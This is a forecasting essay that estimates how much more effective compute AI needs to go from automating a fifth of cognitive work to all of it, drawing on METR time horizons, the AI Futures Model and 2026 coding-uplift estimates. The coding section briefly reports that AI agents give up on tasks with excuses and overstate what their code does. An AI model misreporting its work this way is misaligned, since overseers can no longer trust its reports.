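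The third row also has a unit problem, because its 4 OOMs are in the AI Futures Project's unit. Judging by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are only about 2.7 OOMs apart in Davidson's unit. That makes the slope 0.57 and puts a one-month horizon 3.3 OOMs from GPT-5 and 1.1 from GPT-6 Astra. A commenter on the 2025 post asked OpenAI's o3 to guess the effective compute of each OpenAI model and got a similar answer, about 3.5 OOMs from o3 to a one-month horizon, but admitted that this didn't really make sense.

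### Compute or the calendar?

All these slopes assume that longer horizons come from more compute. But horizons have lengthened year after year while compute has grown and algorithms have improved, so anything that rises steadily would appear to explain the trend. In the 2025 post, task length correlated better with release date than with training compute. Qwen2 72B, for example, was trained with about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but has a much longer horizon.

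The slope is the horizon's growth rate divided by the growth rate of effective compute. A horizon that doubles every seven months gains 0.52 OOMs a year. Effective compute was gaining 1.08 OOMs a year, so the slope is 0.48. At the latest pace, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and gains 1.0 OOMs a year, which raises the slope to 0.93. If effective compute growth has also sped up, to 1.38 OOMs a year, the slope is 0.73.

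The 2025 regression has already forecast poorly. Its author calculated that 1e31 FLOP would give a horizon of about 2.5 months. By the same fitted line, a 40-hour horizon would need at least 4e28 FLOP. The largest training runs of late 2026 have probably used about 7e26 FLOP, so AI reached a 40-hour horizon with roughly a sixtieth of the predicted compute or less. A commenter on the post had warned that the slope would change once companies spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining.

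Scaling up physical compute alone doesn't seem to have driven the growth in task horizons. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, observed that several companies had trained models with much more compute than GPT-4 used, and had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning, without a very large jump in horizons. Progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

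The slopes also depend on the assumption that every tenfold increase in task length is equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, for how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's. On their curve, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

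GPT-4's horizon was inside that easy stretch and GPT-5's was beyond it, so the slope between them may overstate how much horizons grow with compute on longer tasks. If the stretch from 4 to 30 minutes required no compute, all 4 OOMs went into the climb from 30 minutes to GPT-5's 137, the slope falls to 0.16, and a one-month horizon is 11 OOMs from GPT-5. This is too pessimistic, since it implies that GPT-6 Astra needed 7.5 OOMs more than GPT-5 to reach a working week, while effective compute has grown by only about 2 OOMs since GPT-5, even at the AI Futures Project's fast rate. Either long tasks have taken less compute to learn than the old data suggested, or METR's estimates of how long people would take on them are too high.

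### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat the overlap between compute and algorithms as cause and effect. In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, which also take compute. A company whose supply of chips grows more slowly loses twice, since both its training runs and its experiments grow more slowly. Once progress settles into a steady pace,

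future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

so if compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon. "Compute" here means everything a company spends on research and development, including experiments. For OpenAI, that total and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

To check the first part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them mostly reflect compute. On a log scale, the horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about 4 OOMs, with similar slopes for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. This is the best evidence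 here that compute by itself lengthens horizons. But it comes from only two families, the line flattens slightly for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

They then applied OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute grows at about the usual rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

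Those dates are already outdated because horizons have grown much faster than the seven-month doubling time used to calculate them. A one-month horizon is about two doublings from 40 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it in mid-2027. The 80% horizon would reach a month in early 2028 if it is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Both dates fall before or around the start of the slowdown, which would now mostly delay horizons of a year or more.

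The speed-up is also hard to reconcile with the model. Horizon growth has roughly doubled, from 0.52 to 1.0 OOMs a year, which under the model implies that total research compute also began growing twice as fast. The growth of training runs has not sped up comparably. Easy early gains from reinforcement learning could explain the difference without contradicting the model in the long run. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027 for that reason. METR's November measurement shows no slowdown yet.

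A more basic limitation is that the model treats compute as the only bottleneck in research, which rules out the feedback from AI's own research central to Davidson's framework. If that feedback is strong, a shortage of chips will delay long horizons by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

### How long a horizon does full automation need?

A one-month horizon is a convenient target, but nobody has shown that an AI that reached it could do all cognitive work. Some jobs consist of short tasks, while others involve projects that last for years, though people usually break these into smaller pieces and hand them to one another.

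The choice of target matters more than the choice of slope. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, and counting a year as 12 working months, the effective OOMs needed are:

| Target | Slope of 0.38 | Slope of 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| One year | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Ten years | 7.0 | 2.9 |

If AI were at Davidson's 20% mark today, these figures would be estimates of the gap's width. His gap of 4 OOMs would correspond to a target horizon of about eight months on the shallow slope and about a century on the steep one. Horizon data are therefore compatible with almost any width in his range of 1 to 8 OOMs.

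If full automation requires a one-month horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50%, AI's time horizon has to grow by another factor of about five, which adds 1.8 OOMs to the compute gap on the shallow slope and 0.8 on the steep one. A 99% requirement would add more. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

An AI's task horizon also depends on which people it is compared with. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of a project, like new hires. When METR gave contractors some of its own internal coding problems, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor a week might therefore take an experienced employee two to eight hours.

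Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is larger in practice. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work, Naam estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. On the shallow slope, closing that difference would take about 4 OOMs. But Naam's comparison converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, which adds error, and some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible for anyone.

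If Naam is right, full automation is further away, but the gap isn't necessarily wider. Suppose AI's horizon on real work is a fortieth of its horizon on METR's tasks, whatever the job. Then the measured horizons AI needs to reach the 20% and 100% marks are both 40 times as long, and the gap between them in OOMs stays the same. The gap changes only if the discount differs between kinds of work. It probably does, since METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

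### Could the horizon grow without limit?

The calculations so far assume a constant slope. Some forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last, because an agent that catches its own mistakes doesn't have to fail just because a task is long.

Imagine an agent that makes one serious mistake for every hour of human work in a task. If it catches 90% of them, an uncaught mistake occurs on average every 10 hours. Assume that any uncaught mistake ruins the task and that mistakes are independent. The 50% horizon is then

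0.69 ÷ (mistakes per hour × share uncaught)

which comes to 6.9 hours. Catching 99% of mistakes raises it to 69 hours, and catching 99.9% raises it to 690. An agent that caught every mistake would have no limit at all.

Whether this means faster-than-exponential growth depends on how much compute it takes to catch the last few mistakes. If going from catching 99% of mistakes to 99.9% takes as much compute as going from 90% to 99%, each tenfold increase in the horizon takes the same amount of compute and growth is still exponential. If a finite amount of compute is enough for the agent to catch essentially every mistake, the horizon grows faster than exponentially as compute approaches that amount.

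Some evidence suggests that recovering from mistakes matters. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with stronger reasoning and tool use. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that don't reason before answering. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 model's accuracy stayed fairly stable even at the hundredth turn. However, asking a model to reconsider can also spoil correct answers, according to the same paper. The net benefit depends on how many more mistakes the model fixes than it introduces.

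Agents also fail for reasons other than uncaught slips. If uncaught slips were the only cause and occurred at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but GPT-5's was less than a fifth. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed probably required something it couldn't do, so catching more slips wouldn't have helped.

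METR found that an exponential curve fitted the task-horizon data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. Doubling times have since fallen from seven months to 3.6. But the 131-day estimate for the period since 2023 has a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days, which includes 3.6 months (about 110 days). A single change to a faster exponential, around the time reasoning models arrived, would explain the data about as well as continuous acceleration.

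Acceleration makes little difference for a one-month target. If each doubling takes 10% fewer OOMs of compute than the one before, starting from the shallow slope at 40 hours, the distance to one month falls from 1.6 OOMs to 1.5. The distance to ten years falls from 7.0 to 4.8, and an unlimited horizon is 7.8 OOMs away. Acceleration therefore matters most if full automation requires very long projects, in which case it would considerably reduce the compute needed.

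### The 2023 worry about month-long training tasks

Davidson's 2023 horizon-length argument is that training on month-long tasks might take over 5 orders of magnitude more compute than training on ten-second tasks. It assumes that training compute rises in proportion to the length of the work that each piece of feedback covers.

The overall trend is consistent with training compute rising in strict proportion to task length, since at the latest pace horizons and effective compute are growing at nearly the same rate. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is evidence against it. GPT-4o levels off at about ten minutes, while o3's horizon was about an hour and a half. Better pretraining explains little of the difference, and in Ord's illustration reinforcement learning used only about 10% as much compute as o3's pretraining. If total training compute rose in proportion to task length, a ninefold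 longer horizon should have required a far larger increase.

The Llama and Qwen families are also evidence against the strict version of the argument. Their task horizons lengthened as pretraining compute grew, and in pretraining a model gets feedback on every token. Feedback on short spans can evidently teach a model skills that help with longer tasks, at least over the range those models cover.

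The worry is still partly justified, because reinforcement learning started with so little compute that its use could have grown in proportion to task length without noticeably changing the total. Now that companies use about as much compute for it as for pretraining, any further increase would show up in the total. But for the kind of software task METR uses, most of the increase in task length has already happened. Even if compute rose in strict proportion from here, going from 40 hours to a month would add only 0.6 OOMs. It might add less, since agents finish tasks several times faster than people and so get feedback sooner.

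Software is a favourable case because a program can check the result as soon as the agent finishes. A drug company may wait years to learn whether it chose the right compound, and a faster agent doesn't shorten the trial. If AI can't learn to make such decisions from quicker or more indirect feedback, the 2023 argument still applies to them in full, and they would be among the last tasks to be automated. Davidson gave the argument little weight, so dropping it for software while keeping it for these decisions wouldn't change the 4-OOM estimate much.

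## Coding agents and the distance to automated coding

Partial automation has gone further in programming than in any other large field of paid work, so coding is a small-scale test of Davidson's gap. If we knew how much more effective compute AI needs to do all of the coding than to do a fifth of it, we would have one measurement of a gap that Davidson had to guess.

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, comes closest to estimating this. Davidson's simulation and *GATE* assume a width for the gap, but this model extrapolates from what AI systems have done so far (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). The first milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

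### From effective compute to finished code

The model projects effective compute and converts it into the share of coding tasks that AI can do. It then adds AI's work to people's to get the company's total coding labour. The coding uplift is that total divided by what the engineers would produce without AI. More coding labour speeds up experiments and improves algorithms, which raises effective compute further, though a shortage of chips for experiments limits the effect.

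The share of tasks automated, f, follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

f = A / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is effective compute in OOMs, x₀ is the middle of the curve, k is its steepness and A is its ceiling. The AI Futures Project sets the ceiling slightly above 1, so the curve reaches 100% at a finite amount of compute. With a ceiling of exactly 1, people would always do some coding tasks better than AI, which the project considers unrealistic.

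A separate parameter sets the shape of the curve. AI may become able to do the last tasks almost all at once, or there may be a long tail of tasks it still can't do long after it has learned to do most of the work. The effect is easiest to see by changing the ceiling while holding the steepness fixed. In this table, k is 1 and the ceilings are invented.

| Ceiling | OOMs from 20% to 50% | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 100% | Total |
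|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| 1.01 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The three curves are almost identical up to 50%, but the last tenth of the tasks takes five times as many OOMs in the bottom row as in the top row. AI's progress on the first half of coding tasks therefore provides very little evidence about how many OOMs the last tasks will take.

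There is some evidence for a long tail. *My picture of the present in AI* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that by April 2026 AI could often complete coding tasks that would take the best experts months or even years, provided that success was easy and cheap to check. For engineering tasks drawn at random from an AI company's own work and weighted by value, it estimates that AI matched an engineer familiar with the code only on tasks that would take the engineer up to about five hours.

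A working month is 33 times longer than five hours. Based on the slopes from METR's time horizons, lengthening a horizon 33-fold takes between 1.6 and 4.0 OOMs. This is a crude measure of the gap between the easier and harder parts of programming, and it rests on Greenblatt's impressions, but it suggests that coding alone could have a gap nearly as wide as Davidson's.

Greenblatt attributes part of the difference to the AI's bad habits, such as giving up on a task and making an excuse, or overstating what the code does. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks such problems could become the main obstacle to an Automated Coder. A company can't dismiss its engineers if it needs them to check whether the AI's reports are accurate.

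### Three ways to set the requirement

The model originally set the compute needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a chosen length. Nobody knows the right length, and the estimate depends heavily on how much easier each doubling gets. In mid-2026 the project added two alternatives, revenue and coding uplift.

The forecaster fits a curve relating the leading AI company's annual revenue to its ECI score. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster then guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an Automated Coder, and uses the curve to find the corresponding score.

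That income is hard to estimate, and it also depends on things other than ability, such as profit margins and how many chips a company reserves for customers. Even the recent growth rate is unstable. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and becoming a larger part of the total. The AI Futures Project expects five- to sevenfold growth from here.

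The project prefers coding uplift. The forecaster enters today's uplift and the time that (uplift − 1) takes to double, and the model finds the curve that fits both. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help. This method needs no guess about horizons or income, and forecasters disagree less about the uplift an Automated Coder would provide. But it fits the curve to progress AI has already made, so the length of the tail still depends mostly on the curve's assumed shape.

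All three methods give similar dates, which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, takes as a reason for somewhat more confidence. It is only a small reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method and all the methods share one projection of effective compute. The project admits that its forecasters may have subconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their views, and Eli Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before settling on inputs.

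### Kokotajlo's 21 months in orders of magnitude

Kokotajlo's median estimates in mid-2026 were an uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The quantity that doubles has to rise from 1 to 19, so the number of doublings is

log₂(19 ÷ 1) = 4.2

and 4.2 doublings take about 21 months. (The project has since published newer forecasts, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, discusses.)

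The project put the best ECI score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, the score would rise about 27 points in 21 months, so the Automated Coder would score around 188.

There are several possible exchange rates for converting points into OOMs. The results below are rough derivations from Kokotajlo's inputs, and the project did not publish them.

| Basis for the exchange rate | ECI points per OOM | OOMs to an Automated Coder |
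|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 as 4 OOMs | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 as 1 OOM | 8.8 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute growing 1.38 OOMs a year | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| Effective compute growing 1.08 OOMs a year | 13.9 | 1.9 |

The 3.0 result best matches Davidson's unit, because it comes from a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. All four results assume that ECI points keep the same value as scores rise, and that uplift keeps growing at today's rate per point. In the full model, uplift depends on effective compute, not the date. So if AI progress doubled to 30 points a year, the 27 points would take 11 months instead of 21, but the distance in OOMs would be the same.

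To compare 3.0 OOMs with Davidson's gap, we also need to know what fraction of coding tasks AI has automated when the uplift is 2. Davidson's rule is that automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. An uplift of 2 therefore means AI has automated between 21% and 50% of coding tasks.

If the true share is 21%, AI is at the equivalent of Davidson's 20% mark and the coding gap is about 3 OOMs wide. If it is 50%, part of the gap is already behind us. Davidson's simulation puts 50% automation four-sevenths of the gap below the end point, which makes the whole gap

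3.0 × 7/4 = 5.3 OOMs.

Davidson's figure of 4 falls between the two. This is only weak confirmation, because other defensible exchange rates would move the range to anywhere from 1.9–3.3 to 4.5–7.9.

The target uplift is also uncertain. In the median case, the full model implies an uplift of 32 at the Automated Coder, but Kokotajlo lowers this to 20 because AI can be less efficient than people at some coding tasks and still be able to do them. Using 32 adds about four months, or half an OOM.

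A commenter on the project's update raised a more basic problem, which is that AI can speed people up without being able to replace them. On the simpler version of Davidson's rule, an uplift of 20 means that AI does 95% of the tasks and people do the rest. If working software requires all of the tasks, AI alone can't produce it, and the company would have to keep its engineers. Whether an uplift of 20 marks an Automated Coder therefore depends on how badly AI does the last 5%.

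### How much does AI speed up programmers?

Estimates of coding uplift in 2026 run from 1.04 to 4. Much of the disagreement comes from the question people are answering.

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week. With AI, 20 of those hours go to the engineer's old work, which AI makes 1.2 times as fast, so they yield what used to take 24 hours. The other 20 go to dashboards and extra tests that would have taken 200 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 224 hours, so the engineer might truthfully report being 5.6 times as fast. But nobody would have spent 200 hours on those dashboards. If they are worth only a fifth as much per hour of manual work as the old tasks, the week's output is worth 24 + 40 = 64 hours, and the uplift is 1.6. (The hours are invented.)

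Greenblatt measures the benefit of AI tools by how much a person would have to be sped up without them to be indifferent between the speed-up and the tools. By this measure, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast by April. Asking how much longer the same work would take without AI might give anything from 3 to 20 times. A METR survey from May 2026 also distinguishes speed from value, because people fill their time with tasks that AI does quickly.

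The lowest estimates come from METR's developer study, in which programmers do some tasks with AI and others without it. The AI Futures Project reports the result as an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. In its February 2026 update, METR called its estimate a likely lower bound because the study was missing some of the developers who use AI most and tasks on which AI would have helped a lot. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers who expected a large benefit from AI little reason to work without it.

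METR (2026) also used a method that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR collected 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using Anthropic's Claude Code in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks that people had chosen to give to AI, so they are much higher than the uplift across a whole job.

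In April 2026, Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Mythos Preview gave the highest estimate, an average speed-up of 4x. An earlier survey had given a median of 2x and a mean above 3x for heavy users. The forum user wunan doubted those results because METR had found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to state precisely how large it believes the speed-up is or leave such surveys out of its reports.

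Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but the company's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa nevertheless argues that researchers' uplift is plausibly above 2x.

Kwa considers someone who spends half the week coding and half on other work. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double the person's output, since they would then spend the whole week on the other work. An eightfold rise is hard to explain unless extra code partly makes up for other work, for example by letting a researcher test more ideas. One version of the calculation, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives 2.3 to 2.7. The July 2026 note also lists reasons this could be too high, including wordier code and programs written for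 fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

The table shows how far each estimate would put us from an Automated Coder, given Kokotajlo's doubling time and target. The last column uses 8.8 points per OOM.

| Starting uplift | Basis | Months | ECI points | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | METR's study, low end | 44 | 56 | 6.3 |
| 1.2 | METR's study, high end | 33 | 41 | 4.7 |
| 1.6 | Greenblatt, April 2026 | 25 | 31 | 3.5 |
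| 2 | Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | 21 | 27 | 3.0 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | 13 | 17 | 1.9 |

Some of these estimates conflict less than they appear to. With a five-month doubling time, Greenblatt's 1.6 in early April grows to 2 by late July, which roughly agrees with Kokotajlo's estimate. Greenblatt also privately estimated 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole, which suggests a higher figure for coding alone. The lowest and highest estimates are the least credible, because METR considers its own result too low and the survey responses probably reflect speed more than value.

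The doubling time also has problems. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, a twelvefold rise in (uplift − 1) and a doubling time of about two months. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. The project argues that if employees always exaggerate to the same degree, the growth rate is still right.

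But the exaggeration has probably grown. As people spend more of their week on tasks that AI does quickly, the reported speed-up increasingly overstates the gain in the value of their work. The surveys also differ: the first figure is a median for 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. Greenblatt's estimates of 1.4 and 1.6, made three months apart, imply that the speed-up above 1 doubles every 5.1 months, which supports Kokotajlo's choice of five months.

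### Acceleration at Anthropic, but not at Google

In the most thorough outside investigation of the pace of AI progress, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

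The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on it have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Part of the rise also depends on models that only Anthropic can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are consistent with Mythos being a single jump and the underlying pace staying the same.

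METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR attributes more of the late-2025 speed-up than of the current one to causes other than AI. This is consistent with the view that Anthropic was then getting the same boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had received a year earlier.

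Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, and its work is still better evidence than a staff survey.

An earlier disagreement shows how much wording can matter. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a doubling of the pace of progress, observed or expected, that AI could plausibly have caused. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes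 from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold.

A doubling of overall progress implies much more than a doubling of human work, as Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out, because AI assistance doesn't supply more chips. We can estimate how much more by combining two of Greenblatt's assumptions: that software progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55, and that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. Taking 70%,

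overall speed-up = 0.3 + 0.7 × (labour uplift)^0.55.

For an uplift of 1.6 this gives 1.2, the top of the range that Greenblatt estimated in April. Running it backwards from METR's results, with AI responsible for 80% of the acceleration, gives the labour uplift that Anthropic would need:

| Pace relative to earlier | Part due to AI | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
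| 2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 8.7 |

METR's central estimate therefore requires an uplift of about 4, the same as in the April survey that many people disbelieved. METR's result is hard to reconcile with a modest uplift, so anyone who accepts that progress has doubled mostly because of AI should probably start the Automated Coder calculation well above 2. The match doesn't confirm the survey, because the survey came half a year earlier and the 1.4 estimate needs an uplift of only 2.

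Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI is automating parts of it. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. If we count only the remaining 12% as automated, the simpler version of Davidson's rule gives an uplift of 1.14.

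The 12% is a minimum, because AI may do most of the work on a change that a person steers. It also shows how little AI wrote entirely on its own in one of the most automated workplaces in the world. It doesn't show that AI falls short of 20% by Davidson's standard of what it could "readily" do, because Google DeepMind could hand over more work than it has.

The two companies may be in different positions. In April, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic was getting the largest speed-up and Google DeepMind by far the smallest, because Google's models were worse at coding and its staff probably used AI less. The difference may also be shrinking. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*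 (2026). He said this in an interview and gave no figure to compare with the October report.

### From coding to all cognitive work

Researchers with an Automated Coder would still have to decide what to code. The AI Futures Model calls this skill research taste, which covers choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It matters more as more coding is automated, because even a company with unlimited programmers can run only as many experiments as its chips allow.

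The next milestone in the model is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher's research taste and makes all human researchers unnecessary. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This second milestone is the closest equivalent to the end of Davidson's gap, though stricter, since most paid work doesn't require the best expert in the world.

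The distance from automated coding to automated research depends on how good AI's research taste already is. Lifland estimates that the best researchers have four times the taste of the median researcher. Results from P-Zero Research suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans on research decisions with verifiable answers, and partly because of these results, Lifland raised the assumed rate at which taste improves. But AI does best on verifiable questions in every other area, so the results could easily overstate how well it judges which line of research will produce useful results in two years.

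METR's assessment gives an indirect reason to think that AI is helping with more than coding. Suppose engineering is half of research labour and the other half is a strict bottleneck. Even a coding uplift of 20 would then raise total labour by a factor of only 1.9, which by the formula above would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.3. METR's central estimate is that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.8. Either that estimate is too high, or extra code can substitute for other research work, as Kwa argues, or AI is already doing some of the non-engineering work.

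The evidence is much weaker for the step from automating research to automating all cognitive work. The model's translation from research ability to general ability is "very rough", by the project's own account. Coding uplift doesn't show how much compute AI would need to negotiate a contract or manage a hospital ward. In the model, AI that can do research goes on to learn the rest, partly because it keeps improving its successors. This may be true, but it is a reason to expect a faster transition and doesn't measure how much harder the remaining tasks are.

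AI can't do all cognitive tasks until it can do all coding tasks, so full automation requires at least as much effective compute as automating coding does. With Kokotajlo's inputs, an Automated Coder scores about 188 on the ECI. The trend reaches about 169 in December 2026, which leaves 19 points, or roughly 2.1 OOMs. Davidson's gap is therefore at least 2 OOMs wide if AI is reaching 20% of all cognitive work now, though that minimum is smaller if AI hasn't reached 20% yet.

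Davidson already considered a gap below 2 OOMs unlikely in 2023, so the lower bound rules out little. Coding doesn't set an upper bound either, because the hardest tasks in other fields could need any amount of additional compute. But the compute needed to automate the remaining coding work could be measured. If Google DeepMind published each new model's effective compute and the share of code changes that need a person, forecasters could see how many OOMs it takes for that share to fall from 88% to 50%, and later from 10% to nearly zero.

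## Uneven capabilities and the tasks that remain

In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The same month, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test from Google with questions that models from several companies get wrong, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "jagged", meaning they match experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

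This unevenness might make the compute gap wider than Davidson thought:

1. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves AI most at tasks whose results a computer can check.
2. Other skills improve more slowly.
3. Full automation has to wait for the slowest skill.
4. AI therefore reaches 20% of cognitive work early and 100% late, so the two marks are further apart.

Davidson's estimate of 4 OOMs already allows for some unevenness, so the argument supports a higher estimate only if AI has turned out to be more uneven than Davidson expected in 2023.

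### Two AIs with the same average score

Suppose there are five kinds of cognitive work, each earning a fifth of all wages and each depending on a single skill. AI can do a kind of work once its score for that skill reaches 100, and each OOM of effective compute adds 10 points to every score. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Skill | Even AI | Uneven AI |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | 70 | 90 |
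| Writing | 65 | 80 |
| Planning | 60 | 60 |
| Perception | 55 | 50 |
| Judgement | 50 | 20 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

The even AI reaches 100 in maths and code after 3 OOMs, which puts it at the 20% mark. It reaches 100 in judgement after 5, so its gap is 2 OOMs. The uneven AI reaches 20% after only 1 OOM but needs 8 in total to finish, so its gap is 7. A forecaster who looked only at the average would think the two AIs were equally far along.

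Work usually requires more than one skill. A programmer has to judge which bugs matter as well as write code, and an accountant may have to read a crumpled receipt. The next table shows how the compute gap changes with what the work requires.

| Assumption | Gap, even AI | Gap, uneven AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of work needs one skill | 2 | 7 |
| The same, but judgement improves at half the pace | 7 | 15 |
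| All work also needs a judgement score of at least 60 | 2 | 4 |
| All work needs a judgement score of 100 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, AI can do nothing until its judgement reaches 100, and then it can do everything. This is an extreme version of Davidson's argument that the complexity of real jobs narrows the gap. A weak skill widens the gap if only the last tasks depend on it, but narrows it if nearly all tasks do. The uneven AI is 8 OOMs from full automation in every row except the second, so the gap can be 7 OOMs or zero for the same distance to full automation.

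### Why easy checking helps so much

The best evidence for the first premise comes from software. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt divides tasks into three classes by how easy they are to check:

- software tasks that AI can check cheaply while it works, such as copying the behaviour of an existing program
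- tasks that a company can check during training but AI can't easily check on the job, such as questions for which only the company has the answers
- tasks that are hard for anyone to check, such as deciding what to research.

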